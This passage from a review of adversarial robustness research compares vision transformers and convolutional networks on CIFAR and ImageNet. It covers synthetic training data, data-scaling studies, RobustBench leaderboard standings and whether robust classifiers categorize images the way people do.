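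The WideResNet-94-16 in the last row, trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, is a better comparison for the final ViT-L/2. It also trained for 10,000 epochs, with more synthetic images that were closer to real ones. ViT-L/2 still led by 1.3 points, and by 2.1 points on clean images. This suggests a small advantage for the transformer on a dataset where transformers had usually trailed. However, Wu and colleagues took the WideResNet scores from other groups, whose optimizer, loss weights and rule for stopping training differed from their own.

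ViT-B/2 has a clearer advantage over WideResNet-70-16 in efficiency than in accuracy. It matched WideResNet-70-16 with a third of the parameters and 22 billion operations per image instead of 39 billion. ViT-L/2 lacks this efficiency advantage. It trained about 3.3 times more slowly than ViT-B/2 on the same hardware, which implies roughly 70 billion operations per image, nearly twice as many as WideResNet-70-16.

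On CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 and WideResNet-70-16 had nearly the same robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs (42.74% and 42.67%), although the ViT was 2.7 points more accurate on clean images. ViT-L/2 reached 44.07% after 6,000 epochs. Against l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, with matching training, ViT-B/2 scored 85.40% and WideResNet-70-16 scored 84.86%.

The synthetic images made a much larger difference than the choice of network. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different shares of synthetic images and tested it with PGD-40, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

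| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| all | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Without synthetic images, ViT-B/2 lost 17 points of both robust and clean accuracy. Training on synthetic images alone worked almost as well as the best mixture. Wu and colleagues infer that ViTs need especially large amounts of data, because their ViT did best with 90% synthetic images, while earlier work had found 80% best for WideResNets. But the ViT's scores at 80% and 90% differ by only 0.25 points. Wu and colleagues also trained no WideResNet without synthetic images, so it is unclear which family depends on them more. WideResNets benefit too. Earlier WideResNet-70-16s trained with one million synthetic images scored about 64% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% with 50 million better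 ones, although the training recipes also differed.

### Scale without adversarial training

Large datasets might also make networks robust without any adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) examined this in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, using 36 published models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They call their tests black-box attacks, but none of the image changes are tailored to the network. The changes fall into six groups: random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the image, added objects from the COCO dataset, common corruptions, and artistic renditions. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies after a change, averaged over the six groups.

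Zimmerli and colleagues fitted this rate to the number of training images $D$ and the number of parameters $P$, first separately and then together:

$$\text{ASR}=55.53-3.16\log_{10}D$$

$$\text{ASR}=141.18-13.39\log_{10}P$$

$$\text{ASR}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}D-12.53\log_{10}P$$

In the first formula, ten times as much data lowers the success rate by 3.2 percentage points. In the combined formula, it lowers the rate by less than half a point, while a model ten times as large lowers it by 12.5 points. Large models usually train on large datasets (the correlation here is 0.59), so most of the apparent benefit of data in the first formula comes from model size or something else that large models share.

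Data quality may be one factor in robustness. DINOv2-G, a transformer trained without labels on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Models trained on 155 times as many web images came close to matching it. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objectives matter more than raw scale. But model size has by far the largest effect in their combined formula, which does not fit this conclusion well.

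The conclusion about architecture has even less support. Only three of the 36 models are mainly convolutional: ResNet50, YOLO11m and ConvNeXt-L. The first two did badly, but they are among the smallest models and were trained on ImageNet alone. Swin-L was trained on the same data and did well, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to its architecture and training procedure. But it has about eight times as many parameters as ResNet50 and takes 384-pixel images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either architecture or training procedure.

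In one experiment that held the architecture fixed, Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 for three epochs on ImageNet, covering half of the images with a geometric mask. On the hardest type of mask, the fine-tuned model and DINOv2-B came closest to the six human participants, while the ordinary ResNet50 did badly even when the mask was faint. The training generalized to new mask shapes but not to new colours.

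None of these results can replace a test with adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255, because they concern visible changes that nobody optimized to fool the model. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

### The leaderboards

RobustBench ranks ImageNet networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used the 24 highest-ranked entries as of February 2025. In August 2025, a software index recorded that RobustBench's code repository had last changed on 31 March 2025, so these standings are well over a year old.

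Twelve of the 24 are transformers (seven Swins, three XCiTs and two ViTs with convolutional stems). Nine are CNNs, six of them ConvNeXts. The other three add a defence to an already trained ConvNeXt-L or Swin-L. Two of these use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations of internal features around their average. The third, MixedNUTS, combines the outputs of two networks.

Reznik and colleagues list the accuracy of most entries on the same 1,000 images. The table shows the highest scores they list, none of which involves an added defence. MIMIR is a training method from 2024.

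| Network | Training | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | Liu, Dong and colleagues | 196.5M | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| Swin-L | MIMIR | 196.8M | 79.0% | 61.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 198.1M | 78.1% | 60.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Liu, Dong and colleagues | 197.8M | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 88.8M | 77.1% | 58.5% |
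| Swin-B | MIMIR | 87.8M | 77.6% | 57.7% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 87.1M | 76.8% | 56.0% |

Wang and colleagues list ImageNet as the only training data for the networks of Liu, Dong and colleagues and those of Singh and colleagues, though Singh's group started from networks with standard training.

The closest comparison at this size is between Liu, Dong and colleagues' Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, which have almost the same number of parameters and the same form of adversarial training. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points on the 1,000 images and by 1.1 points (59.6% against 58.5%) on the leaderboard's own 5,000. Their base versions were only 0.3 points apart on those 5,000 images. Swin may therefore gain slightly more from size, but a one-point difference is too close to the sampling error to establish this. Changing the test resolution of Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L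 made a larger difference to its score, 1.7 points.

The ImageNet leaderboard does not include the highest published scores. None of its 24 entries is an AdvXL model, although Wang and colleagues reported 71.0% for one on the same 5,000 images with the same attack. The top of the list therefore depends partly on which models research groups submitted.

Wu and colleagues report that Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 took first place on CIFAR-10 in July 2024 with 73.71%, ahead of RaWRN-70-16. Both are CNNs trained with synthetic images. The transformer ViT-L/2, with 74.97%, would have taken first place at that time.

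### Agreement with human categories

A robust network might be expected to categorize images much as people do, since small changes fool neither. Reznik and colleagues tested this on four networks trained against three-step PGD at 4/255: ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L from the table above, a ResNet-101 (42.2% under AutoAttack) and a ViT-B/16 (49.7%).

They searched for images on which two networks confidently disagree. For networks $f$ and $g$ and two classes $A$ and $B$, the search lowers

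$$-\log f(A\mid x)-\log g(B\mid x)$$

which is smallest when $f$ is certain that the image $x$ shows $A$ and $g$ is certain that it shows $B$. An image generator produced every candidate, so the results contained object-like forms instead of noise. The search adjusted only the generator's input and needed no gradients from the networks. Using eight classes, such as lion and race car, and all six pairs of networks, Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 images. Sixty participants then chose between the two classes, with ten judgments per image.

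ResNet-101 agreed with the participants' choices 51.3% of the time, ConvNeXt-L 50.8%, Swin-L 49.3% and ViT-B 48.6%. A participant agreed with the majority of the others at least 85% of the time. Even on images that all ten participants classified the same way, no network did clearly better than chance.

Average agreement is near 50% by design, because whenever one network of a pair matches a person's choice, the other does not. One network could still score higher than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who shared one network's category preferences, that network reached 85 to 88% agreement. No network came close to that level with real participants, so none of the four has category boundaries like a person's.

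Agreement was higher, at 65 to 72%, on images made to separate two other networks. Seventeen other leaderboard networks averaged 67.3% agreement with people over all the images, compared with 81.3% between pairs of people. Among these 17, neither size nor robust accuracy was significantly related to agreement with people. The images are well outside the 4/255 radius around any training photograph, so the result does not cast doubt on the networks' robust accuracy.

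The two CNNs came slightly closer to human judgment than the two transformers. When Reznik and colleagues also took confidence into account, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L agreed with people weakly but better than chance on the images aimed at them, while Swin-L and ViT-B did not. The differences between networks were not significant on those images, but both CNNs scored significantly higher than both transformers on images aimed at other networks. ResNet-101 was the least robust of the four, so agreement with people did not track robust accuracy. Architecture may not explain the differences either, because ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule, a different optimizer and weaker augmentation. Reznik and colleagues had only one trained copy of each network and decline to attribute the differences to design.
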